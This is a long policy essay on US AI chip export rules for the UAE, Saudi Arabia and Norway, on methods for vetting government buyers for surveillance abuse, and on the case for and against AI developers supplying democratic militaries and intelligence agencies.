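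In July 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a similar site in Norway with 100,000 Nvidia chips and 230 megawatts of power, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the first phase in Abu Dhabi would hold roughly 87,000 chips and the full gigawatt about 435,000, though newer chips may each need more power.

Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42 is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns. In May 2025, Nvidia announced a first delivery of 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain. That November, the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 to each receive exports equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. xAI plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain.

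US export rules for the two countries have since diverged. On 10 July 2026 the United States let the UAE's government and approved companies import AI chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the change to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy towards Iran. The July rule did not benefit Humain, and BIS kept licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia.

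### US chip rules since January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration published its diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), 18 allies were exempt, about 120 countries faced caps, and adversaries such as China and Russia could buy nothing.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) includes repression among its reasons for the rule, citing a US intelligence assessment that AI could assist human-rights violations, "such as through mass surveillance". But a cap on the number of chips does little about that danger, because it doesn't restrict how a buyer uses the chips it is allowed to buy.

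In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Some older requirements remained. In May 2026, BIS guidance confirmed that exporters still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, even if the chips were going to another country (BIS, 2026).

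A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- **More countries.** Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent.
- **Rented chips.** Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries.
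- **Existing data centres.** Those already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- **The diffusion rule.** BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights.

For rented chips, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

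All of this mainly concerns leakage, the risk that a rival state gets hold of American technology. BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions by computing remotely. Even the January 2026 rule that opened a route for some chip sales to China has this focus. The certifications listed in the summary of Federal Register (2026) cover American supply, the recipient's security procedures and independent testing of the chips, but not how Chinese police might use the chips.

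There are exceptions. Since 2020 BIS has had a policy of considering human rights in almost all licence applications. BIS says its guidelines also require data-centre operators seeking advance approval to have a plan for "respecting human rights" or a record of doing so, and to have no ties to certain military or intelligence bodies. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the human-rights clause was still in the regulations in late August 2026, though the November rule may have removed it along with much of the diffusion rule. The clause applies to the company that runs the data centre, but the greater danger may come from the government that rents the data centre.

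### What the UAE had to promise

The July rule is a good test because its conditions are public. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names three groups that can receive advanced chips without a licence. The first is UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not their contractors or state-owned companies. The second is G42 and its affiliate Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they haven't become US companies by then, they must apply again. The third is eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

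Some press reports exaggerated the change. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that the rule widens access to license exceptions but doesn't abolish licensing. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) also stresses that each company needs its own approval. Ministries, however, are approved automatically.

BIS cites as its reasons the UAE's help against Iran, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its controls on re-exports. In a separate announcement, BIS (2026) adds that the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI projects with investment in American ones. None of the rule's conditions concern searches of citizens' data, judicial independence or the treatment of journalists.

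The rule also removes an opportunity to examine the buyer's human-rights record. Officials can consider that record when an exporter applies for a licence, but they don't review a sale to a ministry if it needs no licence. The rule even extends a licence exception to some goods on the "crime control" list, which covers mainly police equipment that the United States controls partly on human-rights grounds.

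Critics of the rule have focused on China. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports their worry that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate", according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. The November rule partly answers the critics, because UAE buyers are still subject to export rules on prohibited end uses, and BIS placed the new limit on rented chips among those rules.

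Domestic surveillance needs far fewer chips than any of these limits allows. In the earlier example, a state reads 1,000 words a day from each of 16.4 million people, or about 25 billion tokens a day including the model's notes. Assuming a chip running a small model handles 5,000 tokens a second, the state needs about 60 chips. Any cap high enough to allow a useful data centre would also allow this, so the seller has to consider who the buyer is and what the chips are for.

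### A vetting method

Arms exporters already decide which foreign governments may buy from them, and companies can draw on similar guidance for other products. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, companies should look for harm that customers might cause with their products and prioritize harm that would be severe or irreversible. In 2020 the US State Department published advice on applying these principles to sales of surveillance technology to foreign governments. An AI developer could adapt this guidance into four checks.

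1. **Domestic checks.** An index such as Freedom House's gives a starting point. The developer should then ask the earlier questions about court approval and access to logs, and find out whether the government obeyed the last court ruling against its security services.
2. **The end user.** The developer should vet the office that will use the model, because a health ministry and a secret police force can belong to the same government. It should also find out who owns and chairs any company buying on the state's behalf.
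3. **The ability to withdraw.** The developer should know how many days would pass between a decision to stop and the buyer's loss of access. It should also know how much of its own revenue or investment comes from that buyer, since this affects whether it would ever decide to stop.
4. **Resale.** The contract should name everyone who may use the model or the chips. BIS already requires buyers with advance approval to keep records and admit American inspectors, according to BIS, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that its data-centre scheme also required security assurances from the host country.

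A developer shouldn't average the results, because a good contract against resale doesn't make up for a secret police force as the end user. A better rule is that the weaker a government's domestic checks are, the easier the product must be to withdraw. A government with strong courts might receive a custom model for its own network. One with weak courts should get no more than access to a model on the seller's servers, and the seller may have to deny its security services any access.

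### The UAE and Norway

The UAE and Norway are a useful comparison because OpenAI's plans for them involved similar numbers of chips. The scores come from the 2025 edition of Freedom House's *Freedom in the World*, which rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100.

| Check | UAE | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House score | 18 | 99 |
| Planned chips | About 87,000 in the first phase (estimate) | 100,000 by the end of 2026 (2025 target) |
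| Domestic checks | Hereditary rulers; a partly elected council that only advises | A court approves searches of bulk intelligence data, and a committee chosen by parliament inspects the services |
| End user | G42, whose chairman in 2025 was also the national security adviser; any ministry may import chips | Private companies planned to own the site, so each state user needs its own check |
| Ability to withdraw | Good for access on a US company's servers, poor for chips G42 owns | The same technical limits, but courts could hear a dispute |
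| Resale | G42 wants to sell AI services abroad | Depends on the site's contracts |

The UAE's record on the second check is poor. In 2016 the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human-rights activist, with spyware sold only to governments. The authorities arrested him the next year and imprisoned him. The influence operation that Anthropic linked to UAE officials is a more recent reason for concern.

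Given these answers, a developer could still sell an Abu Dhabi hospital ordinary access to a model that runs on an American company's servers, but it should refuse to provide the interior ministry and state security with a custom model or weights. The armed forces are a harder case. A tool that only tracks incoming missiles is of little use against journalists, but a general model for intelligence analysis could easily be used against them. Resale needs particular attention because G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export business, and a government that a developer had refused might buy them from G42.

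Norway passes most of the checks, but sales to it should still carry conditions. Its intelligence service can collect cross-border communications in bulk, so a developer supplying it could reasonably require that the model search them only with a court's approval. Norwegian law already calls for that approval, so the service would lose little by agreeing.

### Whether to sell to autocracies at all

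Supporters of these sales argue that they bring influence. In July 2025 the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) set out to have American AI technology, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide. There is some evidence that a supplier can change a buyer's behaviour. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to the American side's request to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. This doesn't show that the UAE would accept limits on surveillance, which affect its rulers' power much more directly, but a seller would have to ask to find out.

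Money is a simpler reason. Developers need computing power to keep up with their competitors, and Gulf states can pay for data centres that private investors might not fund. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he said that never letting a bad person profit from Anthropic's success was a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

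Amodei distinguished investment from infrastructure and still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, arguing that they would give authoritarian governments control over part of AI's supply chain. The difference is real, because an investor with a small stake doesn't get the model's weights or a building full of chips. But he also acknowledged that the hope of future investment could give these states soft power over the company. In February 2026 MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm that has also invested in OpenAI, co-led an Anthropic funding round. A developer in this position should have someone without a stake in fundraising vet its sales to the UAE.

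The American government has conflicts of interest too. Under the July rule, BIS will "favorably review" chip exports involving MGX. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. None of this proves that the investment influenced the rule, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* gives a different, official explanation. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat an export approval as evidence that somebody has vetted the buyer for the risk of abuse within its own country.

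Finally, supporters argue that if American companies refuse, China will sell instead and gain the influence. The argument is strong for large data centres, where a buyer has few suppliers and stays with one for years. A ministry that wants a model for surveillance, however, can download an open one if it can't buy an American one. Refusing may therefore prevent little, but selling also gives the seller little influence over how the ministry treats dissidents. Refusing does the most good when the seller offers something the ministry can't easily replace, such as a much better hacking model or engineers who will adapt a system to the ministry's records.

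The case for selling is therefore strongest for civilian services that a US company runs and can switch off, and weakest for supplying security services with custom models, weights or engineering help, which the seller can't take back.

### When a democracy changes after the sale

A government can change after it has been vetted. On 13 January 2025 the diffusion rule put South Korea among the 18 most trusted allies, about six weeks after its president had sent troops to the National Assembly. South Korea's democratic institutions survived, so the classification may have been right. But if the troops had succeeded, a military government would have had almost unlimited access to American chips, at least until Washington changed the rule.

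Poland is an example of a slower change. In 2017 its anti-corruption agency bought Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments under Israeli export licences. Poland's prosecutor general said in 2024 that Polish agencies had used it on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. One target was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's 2019 election campaign. Poland was a member of the European Union, and Freedom House rated it "free" throughout, so screening buyers by country score alone would not have prevented the sale.

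A developer can prepare for this by writing triggers into the contract. For example, it could have the right to suspend service to security agencies if the government postpones an election, ignores a ruling by its highest court, or dismisses the head of the body that oversees those agencies. Both sides would agree on the events in advance, so the developer would not have to decide in the middle of a crisis whether the country was still a democracy. A short contract term also helps, because the developer can decline to renew without accusing anyone.

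Triggers work only for products that the seller can withdraw. A government that has downloaded a model's weights still has them if it later packs the courts, and chips may stay useful for five years or more, longer than most parliamentary terms. A developer that sells either to a democracy is therefore also supplying the winner of the next election.

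## Weighing the case for supplying democratic governments

If any democracy may one day elect a leader who turns on its courts, a developer needs a strong reason to supply its army or intelligence services at all. The usual reason is that leaving democracies without powerful AI would be more dangerous. The argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever any one company decides.
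2. Autocracies will use it to control their own people and to gain power over other countries.
3. If democracies have a clear lead in AI, autocracies will be less able to attack or dominate them.
4. A lead also buys time for safety, because the leader can slow down without falling behind.
5. Supplying democratic governments therefore lowers the total risk of catastrophe.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it will probably improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, scales up AI quickly and keeps chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off joining it than competing with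 it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more military case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared a lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He also thought a lead would help with safety, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months to check that it can control its systems, while one only two months ahead would have no time to spare.

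OpenAI (2024) put the case more mildly, writing that democracies should keep leading in AI and that AI can help deter adversaries and prevent conflicts. In its July 2026 principles, OpenAI added that a democracy can't govern AI responsibly without access to it, but conceded that giving powerful AI to any government risks concentrating power.

Most of this argument is about developing AI first, and a country could do that while its army barely used the technology. The argument for selling to ministries also needs the premise, stated on Anthropic's policy page, that democracies must adopt AI faster than authoritarian countries do.

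### Amodei's hard line

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. He supported arming democracies, but "carefully and within limits". He compared democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it, and noted that safeguards were already eroding in some of them.

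His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds it harder to draw a line on fully autonomous weapons and strategic decision-making, because both have legitimate uses in defending democracies. He wants extreme care with these uses, and perhaps oversight from outside the executive branch.

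Amodei writes that the US constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public places, and that AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He would support new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

The two positions are compatible as long as the customer accepts limits. A developer can sell an army a model that tracks missiles and refuse to help it profile citizens. The positions conflict when the customer will only buy a model without limits. If foreign domination is as terrible as Amodei believes, the argument for arming democracies seems to favour selling even then, but his hard line forbids it. His essay has no rule for this case. A month later he refused the Pentagon's terms, so in practice he put the limits first, though he could expect other companies to keep supplying the Pentagon.

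The limits he defended in February also differed from the essay's. Anthropic's second ban was on lethal autonomous warfare, while the essay's second absolute prohibition is on mass propaganda. His objection to autonomous attacks, that Claude was too unreliable, may weaken as models improve.

Some critics reject the division into good and bad governments. A writer in Current Affairs called Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" and objected to arming a US military whose commander had just invaded another country. The Decoder reported that others pointed to Anthropic's partnerships with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants. These partnerships show that one contractor can serve both an army and a domestic enforcement agency, so a developer can't assume that a tool sold for national defence will be used only against foreigners. They aren't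 evidence that anyone used Claude to track migrants.

### The choice as an inequality

Supplying a democratic government lowers total risk only if:

*(fall in the chance of outside domination × its harm) > (rise in the chance of domestic abuse × its harm) + added risk from racing*

The risk from racing is that countries competing for a lead neglect safety and lose control of an AI system. The numbers below are invented, and the harms are on a scale where outside domination is 100.

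| Input | Supporter | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of outside domination (harm 100) | 3 percentage points | 1 point |
| Rise in the chance of domestic abuse (harm 80) | 1 point | 1.5 points |
| Rise in the chance of losing control through racing (harm 150) | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Expected harm avoided | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected harm added | 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.55 | 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7 |
| Effect of supplying | Lowers risk by 1.45 | Raises risk by 1.7 |

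The estimate for outside domination decides the answer here. The sceptic would also supply if they used the supporter's estimate of 3 points (3.0 to 2.7), and the supporter would refuse if they used the sceptic's estimate of 1 point (1.55 to 1.0). If they swapped both of their other probabilities instead, neither would change their answer.

There is less evidence about how often a lead in AI prevents an attack than about any other input to this decision. Nobody has been able to observe how often this happens, whereas investigators have documented states using AI for surveillance.

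The harms also depend on the size of the lead. If a government far ahead of every other country turned on its own people, no outside power could restrain it. This danger is greater under the arrangement Aschenbrenner expects in *The Project*, another chapter of the series, where the US government takes charge of the leading labs' work. He wants a sane chain of command to make the decisions instead of chief executives, but this would give one executive branch the whole lead. Even so, raising the harm of domestic abuse from 80 to 100 increases the total harm the supporter expects only to 1.75. The harm of domestic abuse would have to reach 225 to cancel the benefit.

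The calculation is more useful for a particular product than for AI in general. In July, OpenAI described giving US and allied agencies access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for public health and biodefence that would be of little use against an opposition party. Its cyber-defence partnerships with countries including Australia, Japan and Poland are harder to assess, because a model that finds flaws in a power grid's software may also find them in a newspaper's. A system that links citizens' phone and travel records does little to deter a foreign army. The supporter and the sceptic could therefore agree to sell the biodefence model and refuse the surveillance system, even if they still disagreed about the table.

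### Whether a lead deters or provokes

The Gulf War shows that better technology can win a war without preventing it. Iraq kept its army in Kuwait past the United Nations' deadline even though it faced a much better-equipped coalition. Deterrence works only if the adversary recognises the other side's advantage and believes it would be decisive. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a state can visibly demonstrate a nuclear weapon, whereas claims about AI are hard to verify. Classified deployments make this worse, since rivals may learn enough about them to be alarmed without being deterred.

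Aschenbrenner concedes that a race to superintelligence would create "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because a country about to fall permanently behind might attack its rival's data centres. He proposes that the United States offer its adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. But the most dangerous period may come before the offer, when the American lead is visible but not yet decisive.

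The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the entente strategy virtually guarantees that China will race too. He called this a "suicide race" because he expects developers to build AI that matches people at essentially all mental work before anyone knows how to control it. Both sides would lose, whoever finished first. The real disagreement may be, as a reader commented under the essay, whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. In the table, the supporter's answer would change if racing raised the chance of losing control by about 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.5.

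A developer could accept Tegmark's whole argument and still make some military sales, such as a translation model for the Pentagon. He favours developing "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific tasks, and he put the military AI of the time in this category. But defence revenue can help pay for more powerful systems, and the Pentagon wants each new model within 30 days of its public release.

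Stefan Bauschard, a commentator on AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead.

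Amodei has also changed his position on how fast AI should advance. In January he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, though he still warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. This is only a partial reversal, because in January he had already suggested using chip controls to gain a few years for more careful development. Still, it weakens the claim that nobody can choose the pace. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* goes further and disputes that AI's current path is inevitable.

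### How long the buyers will stay democratic

Freedom House's 2025 report recorded a nineteenth consecutive year of decline in global freedom. It gave the United States 84 points out of 100, down from 94 in 2010. Freedom House downgraded Hungary, a member of NATO, from "free" to "partly free" in 2019. These ratings make it hard to treat the risk of domestic abuse as negligible, although they don't measure the chance that a government will abuse AI, and the United States still counts as free. The global decline also supports the case for supplying democratic governments, because it means they have more autocracies to defend against.

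A developer that supplies many democracies should expect at least one to elect, or otherwise end up with, a leader who seriously tries to dismantle domestic checks on their power. If it supplies 20 democracies, and each has an independent 1-in-200 chance per year of getting such a leader, the chance that at least one does within ten years is about 63%. The harm would be more limited in a small country, but supplying that country would also have added little to the coalition's lead.

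The emerging coalition isn't purely democratic either. According to Inside Telecom's *US to Build 'Pax Silica' Fortress with Allies for AI Economy*, the US-led alliance on chips, minerals and data centres includes Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar were expected to join. An alliance with autocratic members might still contain China, but it can't rely on its members' elections and courts to prevent abuse. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. It notes that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security-minded response Aschenbrenner expected.

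### Whether rivals' access depends on the sale

Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up by building data centres faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. Neither depends on whether American developers supply the US military. Amodei ranks China second only to the United States in AI, and he thinks that refusing to sell it chips and chip-making tools may be the most important single defence. Selling a model to the Pentagon does not change which models China has, so the sale can reduce danger from abroad only through what the democratic government does with the model.

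This also limits how much supplying democratic governments could help people who already live under autocracies. Amodei concedes that even if rival powers held each other in check, each could still use AI to repress its own population.

Supplying armies might even shorten the lead. Chatham House (2026) finds that high defence spending and a boom in AI with civilian and military uses may give smaller and middle powers an opportunity to catch up. It also warns that bringing AI companies deep into national security could create a powerful "tech-military complex". Democracies that now depend on American suppliers would welcome the chance to catch up, but a shorter lead would leave less time for the safety work that was supposed to justify it.

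### The charge that racing weakens safety standards

Khlaaf and West think the arms-race argument has already made military AI less safe. They contrast that argument with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for judging nuclear risk. Starr suggested that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly matching the risks of everyday life. He thought engineers should estimate the risks but leave democratic institutions to decide how much risk to accept.

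Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers now decide how safe is safe enough, and that they justify a low standard by the need to stay ahead of China. But the United States developed its strict nuclear standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so competition doesn't make such standards impossible.

The paper's example of a real standard is the four levels engineers use to rate safety functions by how often they fail when needed. A function at the lowest level may fail up to one time in ten, and one at the highest no more than one time in 10,000. By contrast, developers' frameworks use terms such as "large-scale catastrophe" without specifying a failure rate. A model can pass general tests and still be unfit to recommend targets, because those tests don't measure how well it does that job.

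Khlaaf and West also argue that hasty adoption could defeat its own purpose, because commercial models bring new weaknesses into military systems that adversaries can exploit, and unreliable models cause mistakes in battle. If they are right, supplying a model could increase the danger from outside, in which case the first term of the inequality would be negative.

One reply, from Aschenbrenner's case for a lead, is that lowering standards for a year or two to move faster could leave room for higher standards when the stakes are greatest. But this works only if the leader then slows down, and Aschenbrenner himself expects a country with a short lead to race "no holds barred".

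OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It says in its July principles that AI must be "reliable enough for the purpose" and that democratic institutions should decide how governments use it. This answers the objection about who decides, at least on paper, but not the one about standards, because the principles give no failure rate.

The paper dates from April 2025, and later results have undermined its doubts about what models can do. In 2026, for example, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects. The concern about reliability still holds, because a model that excels at finding flaws can also make a mistake that no officer would expect. Tired analysts make mistakes too. Khlaaf and West reject this comparison because AI fails in different and less predictable ways, but it seems fair for tasks such as summarising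 documents, where someone can check the result before acting on it.

### If a less careful company would sell instead

Amodei wrote in January, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He was writing about building powerful AI, but people make the same argument about selling it. They say that if a careful developer refuses a contract, a less careful one will take it and the public will be worse off.

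If the replacement is just as good and comes with the same terms, it makes almost no difference whether the careful developer sells or refuses. The argument gives a reason to sell only if the careful developer's limits make abuse less likely. In the table's terms, suppose a careful supplier raises the chance of domestic abuse by 1 point and its replacement would raise it by 1.5. The careful supplier then avoids 0.5 points of risk, or 0.4 units of expected harm, by keeping the contract. If it has to drop its limits to keep the contract, it avoids none of that risk.

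Events in 2026 support part of the argument. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's bans for about two years, so a careful supplier can sometimes get limits into a contract. When Anthropic refused to drop them, its rivals agreed to supply the Pentagon on looser terms.

But that doesn't mean Anthropic should have signed. It could have stayed only by giving up the limits that made its presence valuable. It might have kept some influence through its staff or its model's training, but that is a much weaker safeguard than a ban. Replacing Claude also took the Pentagon more than six months, so a refusal can at least delay a use the developer objects to.

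It is also unclear how much less careful the replacement was, because outsiders can't check most of OpenAI's safeguards. If those safeguards work as the company describes, the public lost less from Anthropic's departure than the difference between the contracts suggests.

The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If every developer signs because it expects the others to, the customer never has to accept a limit, and each company can cite its rivals' contracts as proof that refusing was pointless. A developer that relies on this reasoning should be able to name the specific limit it preserves by supplying the customer, and commit in advance to leaving if the customer removes that limit.

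## Judging whether government rules can replace developers' limits

A developer that leaves because a customer has removed its limits has to hope the law will restrain the customer instead. Many officials think the law should always have done this. Generals take orders from a president whom voters can remove, Congress controls their budget, and judges can rule against them, whereas a chief executive answers to shareholders. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, bases its case on this "unbroken chain of command and accountability".

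People who support a company's refusal to profile citizens may object to its next refusal. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had turned down an emergency request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Sevastopol, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. Voters had no say in that decision, whether or not it was right. A company's limits can also change when it gets a new owner, and two companies can set opposite limits on the same conduct.

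One reply is that any supplier may decline work, which even Thayer, who supported the government against Anthropic, accepted. A refusal before the sale leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. A refusal is more like a veto when there is no substitute or when the operation has already begun, as in Ukraine.

Another reply is that the law changes too slowly. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that lawmakers can write a policy and find "six months later it's outdated". But a company's judgment isn't necessarily better than an old statute, so this reply is convincing only where the law has an identifiable gap.

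The chain of command is a good reason to defer to officials when voters and courts can hold them to account, but not when those officials are dismantling the courts. Each rule should therefore be judged by whether it still binds when the person who controls it is abusing power.

| Rule, and whom it binds | What it forbids | Who can waive or rewrite it | Would a breach become known? | Does it pass the test? |
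|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 memorandum (national-security agencies) | A list of AI uses, including tracking people solely for exercising their rights | The president, who rescinded it in June 2026 | No longer relevant | No |
| Directive 3000.09 (the Pentagon) | Autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human judgment | The defense secretary; the deputy can waive reviews | Perhaps to Congress | No |
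| Budget office memorandum M-25-21 (civilian agencies) | High-impact AI without testing and human oversight | The White House budget office; agencies can waive parts | Partly, through published lists of AI uses | No |
| Fourth Amendment (all government bodies) | Unreasonable searches | Nobody, short of a constitutional amendment, but courts interpret it | Often not, if the search is secret | Yes, if a case reaches an independent court |
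| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (federal agencies) | Wiretaps in the US without a court order, with exceptions | Congress | Sometimes, through reports to Congress or leaks | Partly |
| Executive Order 12333 (intelligence agencies) | Collection outside approved procedures | The president | Rarely | No |

### Rules that a president can cancel

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, a framework published with it regulated three kinds of use: prohibited, high-impact and those affecting federal personnel. According to DataGuidance's summary, the prohibited uses included profiling or tracking people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights such as free expression and assembly.

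That comes close to a ban on listing the opposition's organisers, though an agency could get around the word "solely" by also citing another suspicion. The ban lasted about nineteen months, until a single sentence in Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance".

The new memorandum forbids national-security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, because it covers only what other rules already forbid. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, but the privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that it gives agencies little information on how to do so. Like most such documents, the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can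 enforce in court.

The memorandum also weakens the limits that developers set. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the country's forces depend on. A developer's right to suspend service after a breach looks like that kind of power. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can make exceptions of up to a year. The government has a legitimate reason for this, since software that a supplier can switch off might fail in battle. But if a president asks the public to rely on official rules instead of developers' limits, those rules should be harder to cancel.

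Civilian agencies have more detailed rules. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, they must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and keep people in charge of it. The memorandum exempts national security systems. The exemption depends on the system and its purpose, not on whose records it holds, so a search of citizens' travel data can fall outside the rules if it runs on an intelligence network.

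Trump's June memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a policy for those systems. The policy should "maximize consistency" with the civilian rules, but only "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due by the same date, and outsiders can't check whether agencies follow rules they aren't allowed to read.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in January 2023, is the main US policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. It permits such weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before use.

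A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's standard is looser, because a commander might meet it by using judgment to choose the area and type of target, then leaving each attack to the weapon. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would make the defense secretary report waivers, which would help legislators learn of them but not stop them.

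The directive also focuses on weapons more than on the software that recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Maven, for instance, can influence whom an army attacks without firing anything.

Trump ordered a revised directive by early September 2026, but none appears to be public as of early December. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the last update as a Pentagon official under Biden, told NOTUS he wasn't very worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is a reason to worry less about accidents, such as drones attacking their own troops, but it is less reassuring about a leader who wants to use drones against protesters, who would also want them to be reliable. Horowitz also thinks Congress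 should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

### The Constitution, FISA and Executive Order 12333

The Fourth Amendment meets the test best because no president can repeal it. But someone has to get into court to enforce it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. People who can show this may still lose if the government invokes the state secrets privilege.

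Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 to curb abuse by officials, after investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on activists and political opponents. It generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence, and it makes violations a crime.

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails without the court approval that the law required. The New York Times revealed this in 2005. Nobody went to prison, and in 2008 Congress legalised much of the practice and gave immunity to the phone companies that had helped. USA Today reported in 2006 that at least one phone company, Qwest, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records because it doubted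 that this was legal.

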